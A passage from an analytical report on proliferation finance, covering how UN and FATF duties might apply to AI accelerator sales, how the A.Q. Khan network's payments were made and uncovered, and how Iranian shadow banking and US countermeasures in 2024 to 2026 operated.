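The low score does support the more modest conclusion that most countries struggle even when the UN has supplied the names. Finding buyers nobody has named is harder. Nearly a third of countries did not mention suspicion reports as a way of detecting proliferation finance, and FATF suggests this may be because many do not treat it as a crime.

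### Could an accelerator sale fall within these duties?

Under Recommendation 7, the identity of the buyer matters more than the goods. FATF's definition of "funds or other assets" includes property of every kind, so a rack of servers counts. If the real customer were a listed North Korean company, or a front company acting for one, delivering the servers would breach the freeze even if they were meant for weather forecasting. Recommendation 7 would not apply if no listed party were involved, however dangerous the intended use.

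Other UN duties depend on the destination or the purpose. The server purchase in the earlier example would be treated roughly as follows.

| Who receives the servers, and why | Does Recommendation 7 apply? | Does another UN duty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company with no listed owner, for commercial AI | No | Probably not |
| A Chinese state weapons laboratory | No, unless a listed party is involved | Possibly, under Resolution 1540's export-control duties |
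| An unlisted North Korean company, for any purpose | Only if it acts for, or is controlled by, a listed party | Yes. Resolution 2397 bans exports to North Korea in the customs categories that include computers |
| An unlisted Iranian institute, for nuclear weapons design | Only if it acts for, or is controlled by, a listed party | Probably, under the restored Iran resolutions |
| A non-state group, to develop a biological weapon | No, unless a listed party is involved | Yes, under Resolution 1540 |

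Accelerators bought for a weapons laboratory are the hardest case. Resolution 1540 defines related materials to include items on national control lists that could be used to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Advanced accelerators are on the US control list, and the Commerce Department cited weapons of mass destruction among its reasons for restricting them in 2022. Large computers can simulate nuclear explosions, so on a literal reading accelerators could qualify as related materials.

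But the resolution leaves much of the detail to each country, and the duty to control financing applies to exports that would contribute to proliferation. A general capacity to run simulations would be weak evidence that an export would do so. A contract with a warhead design institute would be much stronger evidence, but a front company is unlikely to disclose such a contract to its bank.

FATF's broad working definition of proliferation finance could also cover accelerators bought for a weapons programme, but it appears in FATF's guidance and studies and does not widen the binding duties. FATF has proposed adding an official definition to its glossary within five years of the study. Even a broad official definition would concern weapons of mass destruction, so it would not cover accelerators that a Chinese company buys to train a commercial model.

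National sanctions can fill part of the gap, but they also need a legal connection to a sanctioned party. In the French electronics case, neither France nor the EU had listed the two trading companies or their owner, although the United States had. The French authorities froze about €1 million of the companies' money because they suspected that a sanctioned Russian company still controlled one of them. They could not have made that argument if the customer had been an unlisted Chinese data centre.

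Banks can still report suspected export evasion where national law or guidance calls for it, as FinCEN's does. According to FATF, American institutions have filed more reports with the Russia search term than with the global one that covers chip diversion. The main reason is that the restrictions on Russia are broader, which makes suspicious payments easier to recognise. Accelerator controls cover far fewer goods, so suspicious payments for chips are probably harder to recognise.

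## Payments in the A.Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan led Pakistan's effort to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons using gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that an enrichment plant needs by the thousand. He later sold the technology to other countries. His network collapsed in late 2003 and early 2004, before the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 and well before FATF wrote its standards on proliferation finance. The case can therefore show what payment records contributed when almost nobody was asking banks to look for nuclear procurement.

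### From buying for Pakistan to selling abroad

Khan started as a buyer. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he needed equipment that Western governments did not want Pakistan to have, so he bought it discreetly through middlemen, mostly in Europe. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) described the middlemen as a loose network without a rigid hierarchy, in a report that relies heavily on the account of one member, B.S.A. Tahir. Some of the middlemen had known Khan when he was in the Netherlands.

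Albright (2006), an American specialist on nuclear smuggling, testified that an effort to arm Pakistan grew into a business that supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea. Pakistan's government funded the purchases Khan made for the country. When he sold abroad, foreign customers paid his network, which passed some of the money to suppliers and kept the rest.

The Khan network's procurement for Pakistan overlapped with its sales to other countries. When the South African engineer Gerhard Wisser pleaded guilty in 2007, he admitted to making systems for Libya's centrifuge plant between 1999 and 2003. According to the National Prosecuting Authority (2007), he also admitted to exporting three pressure vessels for Pakistan's programme in 1995 and forging order forms that year to obtain German vacuum equipment. By 1995 the network was already delivering centrifuge parts to Iran. A bank that noticed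 something odd about a supplier's income could not have told which country's programme the money came from.

### Libya's money and Tahir's companies

Tahir was a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai whose family firm, SMB, dealt in computers. He met Khan after winning contracts to sell air conditioning to Khan's laboratory. In a speech quoted by the Malaysian politician Lim Kit Siang, President George W. Bush called Tahir the network's "chief financial officer and money launderer" and said he used SMB Computers as a front. Because SMB was a real business, regular payments for imported equipment would not have looked strange in its accounts.

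Libya was the network's largest known customer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes, reconstructed the dealings in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). Libya turned down an offer from Khan in 1984, made a deal around 1990 that largely stalled, and returned in 1995. It received 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997. After receiving two of a more advanced model in September 2000, it ordered 5,000 and later raised the order to 10,000. The network subcontracted the work to companies in other countries, and the IAEA identified participating entities in 13 countries.

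American officials estimated that Libya paid about $100 million, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. Tahir told German investigators that he had handled $85 million from Libya, according to the Mail & Guardian's *SA's nuclear bazaar* (2006), which took the figure from Der Spiegel. Both figures could be right if some of the money bypassed Tahir. Libya later gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments, but the agency did not publish the sums. No public record shows which accounts carried the money from Libya to Dubai.

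In 2001 Tahir offered Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company whose factory had about 30 staff, a contract that he said was for oil and gas components. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of uncontrolled aluminium from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore. It machined 14 types of component and sent them to Aryash Trading Company, a Dubai firm, in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The police valued the order at about 13 million ringgit. They traced the deliveries through SCOPE's papers but did not say whose account paid for them.

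SCOPE's bank would probably not have recognised the parts from an invoice. Malaysian nuclear experts who examined photographs of the parts said they could have fitted many industrial or household devices. A delivery note from August 2002 was a better clue. It was addressed to one Dubai company, but the goods went to another on the instructions of Urs Tinner, SCOPE's technical consultant. Even this mismatch could be innocent, for example if a buyer was using another company's warehouse.

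The police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know what they were making. That may be true, but the police were also defending Malaysia's reputation, and the Mail & Guardian reported that the prime minister's son co-owned the company.

Urs Tinner belonged to a Swiss family of engineers. In 2012 he, his brother Marco and their father Friedrich admitted that they had knowingly helped Libya's nuclear weapons programme from the late 1990s until June 2003. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, report in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that the judges presented evidence that the family had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, including 22.5 million from Tahir. Another 800,000 francs came from a front company of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), for which the family had begun to work.

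This is the best-documented payment in the case, though the record is still incomplete. The family had several accounts in Liechtenstein and elsewhere, and Marco, who managed its finances, would not tell the judges even roughly what he had done with the money. The judges suspected that some of it was hidden. Under American pressure, the Swiss government had destroyed most of the accounting records in the case, so the court could not check the family's claims to be poor.

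**South Africa.** Wisser was paid to find a manufacturer for the pipes and controls of Libya's planned 5,832-centrifuge plant. He chose Johan Meyer, whose firm, Tradefin, did the work near Johannesburg. Meyer opened a Swiss bank account. Wisser told the authorities that Meyer had received 38 million rand and that he himself had taken a €1 million commission. Wisser at first insisted that the equipment was for purifying water.

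German investigators suspected that Wisser's commission was up to ten times larger, but they relied on an interview with Tahir. In his plea agreement, Wisser consented to the confiscation of €2.8 million and 6 million rand as proceeds of crime. That figure is firmer, though some of the money may have come from his work for Pakistan.

The table converts the suppliers' known receipts into dollars at approximate exchange rates.

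| Recipient | Reported sum | In dollars | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinner family, from Tahir | 22.5 million francs | about $15 million | Evidence presented in a Swiss court, with many records missing |
| SCOPE | 13 million ringgit | about $3.4 million | A police estimate of the order's value |
| Meyer | 38 million rand | about $6 million | Wisser's statements |
| Wisser | €2.8 million and 6 million rand | about $4.3 million | A confiscation he agreed to in court |

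These sums total about $29 million, less than a third of what American officials thought Libya had paid. They may also overlap, since the Tinners supplied machines to SCOPE and may have bought them with money from Tahir. The remaining $70 million or so presumably went to other suppliers, to shipping, and to Khan, Tahir and their associates, but nobody has published accounts showing how much went to each.

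### The cash from Iran

Tahir told the Malaysian police that in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. Tahir shipped them through Dubai on an Iranian company's vessel. An Iranian paid about $3 million in United Arab Emirates dirhams. The cash came in two briefcases and was kept in the Dubai apartment where Khan stayed on his visits.

The sum, worth about 11 million dirhams, is at least physically possible, since two large briefcases could just about hold it as 22,000 notes of 500 dirhams.

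Independent evidence supports the deliveries but not the payment. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) concluded that Iran received centrifuge equipment from the network between 1994 and 1996, after an offer in 1993. Iran's account of the deliveries matched what some of the network's members told the agency, but the IAEA did not report a price. Tahir is therefore the only source for the $3 million figure, and he had an interest in presenting himself as someone who merely carried out Khan's instructions.

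The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, gave a competing account in which Tahir's uncle, Mohammad Farooq, cashed a $3 million cheque from Iran's atomic energy agency in 1987. The network supplied some centrifuge parts and drawings to Iran that year, so there may have been two payments of the same size. But the newspaper offered no document, and people retelling the story could have turned one payment into two. A cheque would have left records at two banks, which would settle the matter if anyone found them.

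The IAEA also found that Libya had originally ordered most of the equipment that Iran received in those years. If Libya had paid in advance, an investigator tracing its payments would have looked for the centrifuges in Libya when they were in Iran.

### Claims about banks

Several banks and financial firms appear in accounts of Khan's business, usually with little evidence. The best known is the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), a Pakistani-founded bank that regulators closed in July 1991 after discovering enormous fraud. People have linked it to Pakistan's nuclear purchases, and the dates allow that. It could also have handled a payment from Iran in 1987 or from Libya around 1990. It could not have handled the cash Tahir described or the payments for Libya's large centrifuge order, which came about a decade after the bank closed.

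BCCI does not appear in the Malaysian police report, the IAEA's history of Libya's programme, or the Swiss and South African prosecutors' announcements. Its role in Khan's foreign sales is conjecture, which the bank's reputation may have made easier to believe.

The Washington Times (2007) named Clearstream, a Luxembourg company that settles securities trades, as a channel for Libya's secret payments to Khan, but gave no account number, date or amount. It reported that Clearstream had thousands of unpublished accounts, which shows only that someone could have hidden a payment there.

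A third allegation involves cash rather than bank transfers. UPI (2004) repeated a former airline executive's claim that Libya flew suitcases of dollars to Pakistan, sometimes $100 million on one flight. Even in $100 notes, $100 million weighs about a tonne. The claim also appears to concern Libyan support for Pakistan's own programme in the 1970s, so adding this money to the payments for Libya's centrifuges would combine two different transactions.

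Intelligence officials said that Khan and a former aide could not account for funds in their bank accounts, according to a summary by OODA Loop. Unexplained money is a reason to investigate a government scientist, but the officials did not publicly connect it to a particular customer or sale.

### How investigators found the network

On 4 October 2003 the authorities searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, in the Italian port of Taranto. They removed five Libya-bound containers, which the ship's papers described as "used machine parts". The containers held thousands of centrifuge components in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo on them. Tahir had sent the containers from Dubai.

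American and British intelligence already knew where to look. At a meeting summarised in the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, Albright said that the CIA had penetrated SCOPE, the Malaysian company, and that this led to the seizure. Urs Tinner worked at SCOPE from April 2002 until October 2003, so he is the obvious candidate for the source, although the US government has not publicly confirmed it. His father signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company in June 2003. According to media reports, Urs began helping the agency in 2000 or 2001.

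The Swiss judges were less impressed with the family's help. They could not establish how much it had contributed, because the Tinners would not describe it in detail and the United States gave the court no legal assistance. They thought the family had cooperated mainly out of fear and a desire for money, at a time when Tahir was slow to pay. Tahir's late payments may therefore have helped expose the network, through an unhappy supplier rather than a bank.

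Intercepted communications may also have been important. Intelligence agencies seldom reveal them, and the police and court accounts do not identify an intercept that led to the ship. After the seizure, Wisser allegedly sent Meyer the most quoted message in the case, telling him to destroy the equipment: "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all". Meyer kept the equipment and became a prosecution witness, so investigators could have learned of the message from him.

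After the seizure, Libya renounced its weapons programme that December and identified its suppliers. Tahir and Wisser also talked to investigators. The IAEA gave the Swiss authorities a list of two companies and 15 people, according to Swissinfo. According to *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011), from the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland, the criminal case began in October 2004 after a report from the economic affairs ministry and a Swiss intelligence service. None of these accounts starts with a bank's suspicion.

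### What the payment records added

Payment records were most clearly useful as proof. The IAEA used payment and shipping documents, along with interviews, equipment inspections and environmental samples, to check Libya's account of its purchases from 2000 onwards, and judged that account "consistent" with its findings. Libya had lost many documents from the earlier deal, and the agency called its account of that deal only "not inconsistent", a weaker term it used when it had too little information to confirm a statement. Payment records were only part of the reason for the difference, and the agency used the weaker term for Libya's centrifuge purchases as a whole.

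In the Tinner case, the financial evidence helped the judges assess the family's motives. Swiss prosecutors had also investigated money laundering, but too much time had passed, so they dropped all charges except the war-material offences and one son's forgery. In South Africa, tracing the proceeds allowed the state to take money from Wisser, whose prison sentences were all suspended.

There is less evidence that payments led investigators to people nobody had suspected. Swiss prosecutors asked 18 countries for help and shared evidence that contributed to convictions in Germany and South Africa. That evidence may have included bank records, but the prosecutors did not say whether an account led them to a new name. In 2007, the IAEA learned from members of the network that Libya had left its early dealings with Khan out of its official timeline.

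An intelligence agency might have used bank data to find Tahir and kept that secret, just as it would protect an intercept. On the public evidence, though, insiders and seized cargo exposed the network, and financial records mostly helped afterwards.

### Could banks have noticed?

Governments had hardly tried payment tracing, so it would be unfair to conclude from this that it failed. In 2003 a bank in Malaysia or South Africa had no international standard that required it to look for nuclear procurement, no list with Tahir's name on it, and no guidance on what a centrifuge supplier's payments might look like. Nobody knows how many suspicious payments banks would have reported if asked.

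That defence is weaker for the Tinners' banks. Switzerland already required banks to report suspected money laundering, and the family was receiving millions of francs from a Dubai computer dealer through accounts in several places. A bank could reasonably have asked what he was buying. But the Tinners did make valves and supply machinery, so they could have produced an invoice for real goods.

Today's rules would have caught only some of the network's payments. Name screening would have missed Tahir, since no government had sanctioned him. FinCEN's red flags would have been more useful, because they cover orders that do not fit a customer's declared business, such as a computer company buying thousands of machined aluminium parts. No bank could have flagged the cash carried in briefcases until someone deposited it.

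Meyer's Swiss account gave a bank perhaps the best opportunity to question the payments. A South African engineering firm was receiving money abroad for an expensive "water purification" plant, and the bank could have asked to see the contract. The network eventually prepared a fake contract for water treatment plants in Jordan, signed by "Professor Tahir", which might well have satisfied a bank employee who could not judge the engineering.

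A report on that account could still have been useful once investigators knew about Tahir. The South African equipment sat at Tradefin for eleven months after the BBC China seizure, until police raided the works in September 2004. If Tahir's companies had paid Meyer directly, a search for their payments might have led investigators to Tradefin much sooner. The public records do not show which account the money came from.

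## Iran's procurement and shadow banking networks

Iran was one of Khan's customers. Since his network collapsed, Iranian buyers have several times had to change how they pay foreign suppliers. In the early 2000s, an Iranian missile manufacturer could pay through a state bank under the bank's own name. By 2024, the money was more likely to come from a trading company in Dubai or Hong Kong with no obvious connection to Iran.

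### From state banks to gold

Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank, handled much of the missile programme's foreign business. The US Treasury designated the bank in January 2007, alleging that it had served two of Iran's main missile manufacturers since at least 2000 and that in 2005 it had sent more than $500,000 to a firm associated with North Korea's main arms exporter. The UN Security Council listed Sepah in March 2007.

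Other state banks took over some of Sepah's work. Treasury designated Bank Melli, Iran's largest bank, in October 2007, alleging that Melli had taken care not to identify Sepah in transactions and had asked other banks to remove Melli's name from payments. A year later Treasury designated the Export Development Bank of Iran, accusing it of handling Sepah's payments, including some related to weapons. An investigator could at least see from an unaltered transfer from Sepah to a metals supplier which bank the missile programme used.

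Iran then lost most of its ordinary channels for international payments. In November 2008 the United States ended the exemption that had let foreign banks clear some Iranian payments in dollars. In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks that the EU had sanctioned. From February 2013, the threat of American sanctions led countries that still bought Iranian oil to keep the payments in local accounts. Iran could spend that money on goods from the buyer's country but could not freely take it elsewhere.

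Turkey paid for Iranian oil and gas through accounts at Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank. Reza Zarrab, a Turkish-Iranian gold trader, later testified that his companies received Iranian money from those accounts and used it to buy gold, which couriers carried to Dubai. His associates sold the gold there for currency and made payments abroad on Iran's behalf, some of them in dollars through American banks. Turkey recorded about $6.5 billion in gold exports to Iran in 2012, up from very little the year before.

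A new American law closed the gold route in July 2013. According to Zarrab, he and Halkbank officials then used paperwork for fictitious sales of food and medicine, goods the sanctions allowed.

Turkish police, rather than a bank, brought the scheme to public attention when they arrested Zarrab in December 2013. He was soon released, but American agents arrested him in Miami in 2016. He pleaded guilty and testified against Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a Halkbank deputy general manager, whom a New York jury convicted in January 2018. A former Turkish police officer had taken evidence from the original inquiry to the United States. In 2019, prosecutors charged Halkbank itself with helping Iran use about $20 billion in restricted funds. The bank pleaded not guilty, and the charges remain allegations.

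The case concerned how Iran freed its oil money. It revealed much less about what Iran bought with it.

### How an exchange house pays a supplier

Exchange houses change currency and send money for customers. By January 2013, OFAC was warning banks that Iran used exchange houses and trading companies in other countries, so this method overlapped with the gold trade before largely replacing it.

Iran's central bank oversees the present system, which US officials call shadow banking, according to the Treasury release reproduced in Eurasia Review's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran’s Global Shadow Banking Networks*. Dozens of exchange houses in Iran work with "rahbar" companies, bank affiliates that manage sanctions evasion for the banks' clients. Together they use thousands of front companies abroad, most prominently in Dubai and Hong Kong.

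In a made-up example, an oil trader in Asia owes an Iranian exporter $20 million. An importer in Tehran, who secretly buys for the military, owes a Chinese electronics supplier $300,000. Both Iranians use the same exchange house, which controls one front company in Hong Kong and another in Dubai.

| Step | What the exchange house writes in its ledger | What banks outside Iran see |
|---|---|---|
| The oil trader pays the Hong Kong front company $20 million | It owes the exporter $20 million | An oil trader paying a trading company |
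| The importer gives the exchange house $300,000 worth of rials, which it passes to the exporter | It now owes the exporter $19.7 million and the importer $300,000 | Nothing |
| The Dubai front company pays the supplier $300,000 | It no longer owes the importer anything | A trading company paying for electronics |
| The Hong Kong front company sends the Dubai one $5 million | It owes its customers the same amounts, but more of its cash is in Dubai | One trading company paying another, with no clear purpose |

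The exporter gets rials for its wages and bills, the importer gets its electronics, and no money crosses Iran's border. FinCEN (2026) likewise reports in its May alert that front companies receive and send payments abroad, so their clients never have to bring the money home.

The Dubai front company can pay the supplier before any oil money arrives if it has cash from earlier business. An investigator who traces the $300,000 payment backwards will find the Dubai front company, then perhaps the Hong Kong one, and then the oil trader. That trail leads to the exporter, who had nothing to do with the electronics. The ledger in Tehran connects the payment to the importer, and emails or shipping papers might also do so.

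The Iran Center for Exchange of Currency and Gold, an official exchange, now openly connects exporters who earn foreign currency with importers who need it, according to Treasury's account in Israel National News' *Trump administration targets Iran's financial lifeline with new sanctions*. Treasury says the centre facilitates tens of billions of dollars in trade a year and helps Iran trade in yuan and roubles. Most of that trade is presumably civilian, but military purchases can use the same channels as food and machinery.

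Treasury has described in detail a network that belonged to the brothers Mansour, Nasser and Fazlolah Zarringhalam. In June 2025 OFAC designated more than 30 people and companies linked to them, and accused the brothers of laundering billions of dollars through their exchange houses and foreign front companies, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN releases data showing 9 billion in Iranian shadow banking activity* (2025). The front companies, which included Magical Eagle and Golden Pen General Trading, held accounts in several currencies at various banks.

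### Li Fangwei's dollar payments

Suppliers can also hide behind front companies. Li Fangwei, a Chinese metals trader also known as Karl Lee, ran LIMMT, a company in the port city of Dalian. The United States designated LIMMT in June 2006 for supplying Iran's missile programme. The designation should have ended LIMMT's dollar business.

In April 2009 the Manhattan District Attorney announced a 118-count indictment against Li and LIMMT. Prosecutors alleged that between November 2006 and September 2008 Li had shipped Iran's defence industry about 15 tonnes of a specialised aluminium alloy and 30 tonnes of tungsten-copper plates, among other metals. He allegedly kept receiving dollars under other company names. A county prosecutor has no power over a sale from China to Iran, so the charges concerned the payments. Li had allegedly caused banks in New York to make false entries in their records.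 Treasury designated Li himself the same day.

In April 2014 federal prosecutors unsealed further charges, alleging that Li's front companies had made more than 165 transactions in US dollars, worth about $8.5 million, through American banks since 2006. If so, he had continued despite LIMMT's designation, the 2009 indictment and his own designation. In 2013 Li had told Reuters that his company no longer sold to Iran.

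The government also seized more than $6.8 million connected to Li's companies. The companies' accounts were in China, but American law can treat money in a foreign bank as if it were in that bank's correspondent account in the United States. The authorities could therefore take the equivalent sum from the Chinese banks' correspondent accounts and leave the banks to recover it from their customers. Treasury designated eight more of Li's front companies, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. Li has never stood trial in the United States, and the allegations remain unproven.

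The case is mixed evidence for payment tracing. Bank records gave two sets of prosecutors jurisdiction, helped them describe a network and let the government seize a substantial sum. But the charges do not establish that a bank noticed Li first. LIMMT had been on a public list for almost three years before the first indictment, and each new company name apparently escaped detection for a while.

The payments were also small, about $52,000 on average.

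### What FinCEN counted in 2024

FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking*, published in October 2025, is the most detailed public count of these networks. It identifies 2,027 transactions in 2024, worth about $9 billion, with potential links to Iranian shadow banking. All of the money passed through correspondent accounts at US banks. Just 166 companies took part in 95 percent of the activity.

| Type of company | Money sent or received | Share of the $9 billion |
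|---|---|---|
| Likely shell companies | about $5 billion | 56 percent |
| Oil companies | about $4 billion | 44 percent |
| Shipping companies | about $707 million | 8 percent |
| Investment companies | about $665 million | 7 percent |
| Possible technology-procurement companies | about $413 million | 5 percent |

These rows add up to about $10.8 billion, or 120 percent of the total, because FinCEN counted a payment under both the sender's type and the recipient's. Shell companies paid possible procurement companies about $361 million, which appears in both rows, so roughly 87 percent of the procurement figure is also part of the shell-company figure.

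The $9 billion is also a total of transfers, which can exceed the amount of money Iran had. If an oil company sent $10 million to a shell company in Hong Kong, which sent it on to another in Dubai, FinCEN would have counted $20 million. Companies that were likely shells sent about $3.4 billion to one another, so double counting may have inflated the total considerably.

FinCEN began with suspicious activity reports filed between February 2024 and July 2025, and with reports from American banks on correspondent transactions from specified foreign institutions. It kept transactions of at least $500,000 that a bank or its own analysts had connected to Iranian shadow banking, then removed those whose link it could not corroborate. This makes the remaining links more credible, but it also removes the companies that best hid their connection to Iran.

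Companies in the United Arab Emirates, nearly all of them in Dubai, were involved in 71 percent of the money. Companies in Hong Kong sent the most, about $4.4 billion, largely from accounts they held as non-residents at banks in mainland China. These places seem to be central, since OFAC's designations point to them too. But banks also use those designations to decide where to look, which could inflate these figures, and FinCEN's choice of foreign institutions could have had the same effect.

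Banks may not have recognised these payments at the time. The reports continued until July 2025, so a bank could have read about the Zarringhalam designations in June, searched its records, and reported payments from the year before. OFAC designated one Hong Kong oil company only after it had sent nearly $300 million to a likely shell company between February and August 2024. FinCEN did not publish how many reports came before the relevant designation, which would best show whether banks were identifying the companies on their own.

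### Why procurement is the hardest part to see

Possible procurement companies in Oman received 44 percent of the $413 million, those in Hong Kong 25 percent and those in mainland China 13 percent. As a group, the possible procurement companies got most of their money from likely shell companies in Hong Kong and paid almost exclusively electronics and technology businesses. One Hong Kong company sent about $60 million to eight possible procurement companies in Oman and Qatar in five months.

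That pattern is suspicious, but it does not show what the companies were buying. An Omani firm might have been buying missile electronics, or ordinary phones and laptops for Iranian shops, so FinCEN is right to call all of these companies "potential" procurement companies.

Military purchases probably cost Iran much less than $9 billion a year. A tanker of oil can sell for tens of millions of dollars, while a batch of sensors may cost less than a car. Mature weapons programmes in general also spend more of their money on salaries and buildings at home, as Brewer observed.

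But FinCEN's method also makes procurement look smaller. It excludes transactions under $500,000, so the $413 million can represent at most about 826 transactions. The inverters in the Emirati case cost about $25,000. If Li's 165 payments had all been close to their average, FinCEN would have excluded every one. A shell company could also pay a supplier directly, without a procurement company. If FinCEN kept that payment, it would count towards the $5 billion but might not appear in the procurement row.

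Lowering the minimum would capture more purchases, but it would also give FinCEN many more payments to check. The average transaction in the 2024 data was about $4.4 million. An analyst can reasonably investigate a few thousand of those, but investigating every $50,000 payment from a Dubai trading company to an electronics seller is probably not practical.

The warning signs also fit oil money better than procurement payments. In its May 2026 alert, FinCEN tells banks to watch for large, round payments from new Hong Kong companies to trading companies in the Emirates. The $5 million transfer in the example closely matches this description. The $300,000 payment for electronics would look different, because supplier invoices are rarely for round numbers and the payer would have a plausible reason to pay.

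Investigators often need information about the goods or the buyer. In October 2025 OFAC designated a network in Iran, Hong Kong and China for obtaining American electronics for Shiraz Electronics Industries, which makes radars and missile-guidance technology. Eurasia Review's *US Targets Iranian Weapons Procurement Networks* describes another network, from Germany to Uruguay, that acquired equipment including an American-made helicopter. A payment record alone would not show that a component was for a radar, though it could lead investigators from one known buyer to its other suppliers.

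### The measures of 2026

The United States greatly broadened its campaign against Iran's finances in 2026. It began striking Iran alongside Israel in late February. On 11 May, FinCEN issued an alert about Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a military force that answers to the supreme leader and runs its own oil-smuggling networks. FinCEN asked banks to include the search term "FIN-2026-Alert002" in their reports and to mark them as terrorist financing, because the United States lists the Guard as a terrorist organisation. That classification could also help investigators meet the test for a section 314(a) search of banks' accounts.

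According to the alert, Iranian agents also used stablecoins for part of the payment chain and set up digital asset exchanges abroad. Treasury said two exchanges registered in Britain, Zedcex and Zedxion, had processed funds for wallets linked to the Guard. In an earlier case, two Iranian facilitators arranged purchases of more than $100 million in digital assets connected to oil sales between 2023 and 2025.

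On 24 August Treasury launched Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign to isolate Iran financially. Four days later FinCEN proposed cutting off Banque Misr UAE, the Emirati operation of a large Egyptian bank, from American correspondent accounts. Treasury estimated that between January 2024 and June 2026 the bank handled about $1.8 billion for more than a hundred companies with suspected links to shadow banking, according to Willkie's *FinCEN and OFAC target Banque Misr UAE* (2026).

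Measures in September targeted purchases more directly. FinCEN warned banks about Iranian efforts to buy Western aircraft and parts. It also offered whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of any penalties collected for reporting evasion, according to Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting “Operation Economic Outcast” To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026). This offer addresses the ledger problem fairly well, because an employee of an exchange house could identify a customer unknown to foreign banks.

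On 16 September, officials met global banks through the FinCEN Exchange to discuss Iran's revenue and procurement networks, Newsroom America reported. An earlier meeting in the series brought together 16 of the world's most important financial institutions. Such banks process a large share of dollar payments, so a clear description of a payment pattern could help them search their records. FinCEN does not appear to have published any results from the September meeting.

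At the end of the month OFAC designated ten people and organisations accused of buying weapons, components and dual-use goods for Iran's defence ministry. One was the ministry's alleged representative in Beijing, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *OFAC Expands Operation Economic Outcast With Actions Targeting Iranian Procurement* (2026).

### The A7 network

On 1 October, Treasury acted against A7, a payment network created by the fugitive Moldovan oligarch Ilan Shor and a Russian state-owned bank. A7's main customers were Russian companies, but Treasury accused it of also serving Iran's central bank and the Revolutionary Guard.

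The Russia-linked A7 network works much like an Iranian exchange house. A customer gives A7 the supplier's details and trade documents, and A7 settles the customer's side through its internal records. It then assigns one of its companies, called a sub-agent, to appear as the payer in the paperwork and send the money through ordinary banks, according to National Law Review's *Targeting Iran Finance, Treasury Sanctions Russia-Linked Sanctions Evasion A7 Network*. The invoice and payment message therefore match, and a bank that compares them will find nothing wrong.

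OFAC designated A7 as a criminal organisation, and FinCEN proposed barring American institutions from handling transfers that involve its sub-agents. The rule would cover any company outside the United States that A7 controls.

Weapons purchases again account for little of the visible money in Treasury's figures, reported in Shafaq News' *US targets A7 network over Iran sanctions evasion*. Sub-agents processed more than $17 billion between January 2025 and June 2026. Two related companies received nearly $140 million from entities linked to Iranian sanctions evasion. Another sub-agent sent about $1.6 million to a company connected with evasion and weapons procurement. That is less than one ten-thousandth of the $17 billion, but it is only the example Treasury chose to publish, and the total may be much higher.

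### How much did the pressure disrupt?

On 23 November FinCEN published new figures on potential Iranian shadow banking from January 2025 to August 2026. Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026) puts the total at about $14.7 billion and reports that the networks' methods remained fairly consistent. FinCEN also saw a possible fall in volume, which it thought might indicate partial disruption, according to *$14,7 млрд через тіньові фінансові мережі* (2026) from the Ukrainian financial news site Minfin.

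The published totals average $750 million a month in 2024 and $735 million in the later period, a fall of only 2 percent. Minfin cautions against reading the two totals as an annual trend because they cover periods of different lengths. Monthly averages correct for that but could hide a sharp drop near the end.

Differences in reporting could also distort the comparison in either direction. For the 2024 study, FinCEN used reports filed up to seven months after the year ended, but it published the new figures less than three months after August 2026, so banks may not yet have reported some of the later payments. But the advisories of 2025 and 2026 probably made banks look harder for Iranian money. If they found a larger share of it, a flat total would hide a real decline.

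Even a real decline in these flows could have causes other than financial pressure. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions alleged Iran ‘shadow-banking’ networks*, the Strait of Hormuz was still contested in November. Klein (2026), in *‘Iran’s Leaders Are Panicking’*, reported Treasury's claim that Iran had loaded no oil onto ships since August, as a US naval blockade stopped its exports. Lower oil sales would leave Iran with less oil money to move, even without pressure on its banking networks. Some business may also have moved into yuan, roubles or stablecoins, where American banks would not see it.

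Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called shadow banking the regime's "last financial lifeline" and said its leaders were panicking. Treasury also said that intermediaries were keeping money they owed Iran. If so, the networks have become less reliable, which matters to a government short of foreign currency. But these claims come from the department running the campaign, and they mostly concern revenue.

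There appears to be no independent public evidence that Iran bought fewer weapons parts because of the financial measures. It might include Iranian buyers paying higher prices, suppliers refusing orders, or newer missiles and drones containing fewer foreign components, although bombing and the blockade could produce some of the same effects. OFAC's September designations suggest that Treasury thought buyers for the defence ministry were still worth pursuing. Because weapons purchases need only a small share of Iran's foreign money, the government could protect them while cutting almost everything else.

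The November sanctions also included a Dubai company that Iranian exchange houses allegedly used to move funds for Bank Sepah, which Treasury had first designated nearly twenty years earlier.

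## How diverted AI accelerators were paid for

An Iranian buyer has to get around banking sanctions before it can pay a foreign supplier. Most Chinese companies that want restricted accelerators don't have this problem, because US export controls apply to the chips, not to the companies' money. In the prosecutions with published payment details, the money mostly moved by ordinary bank transfer, and the lies were mostly about where the chips would go.

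### Which sales needed a licence

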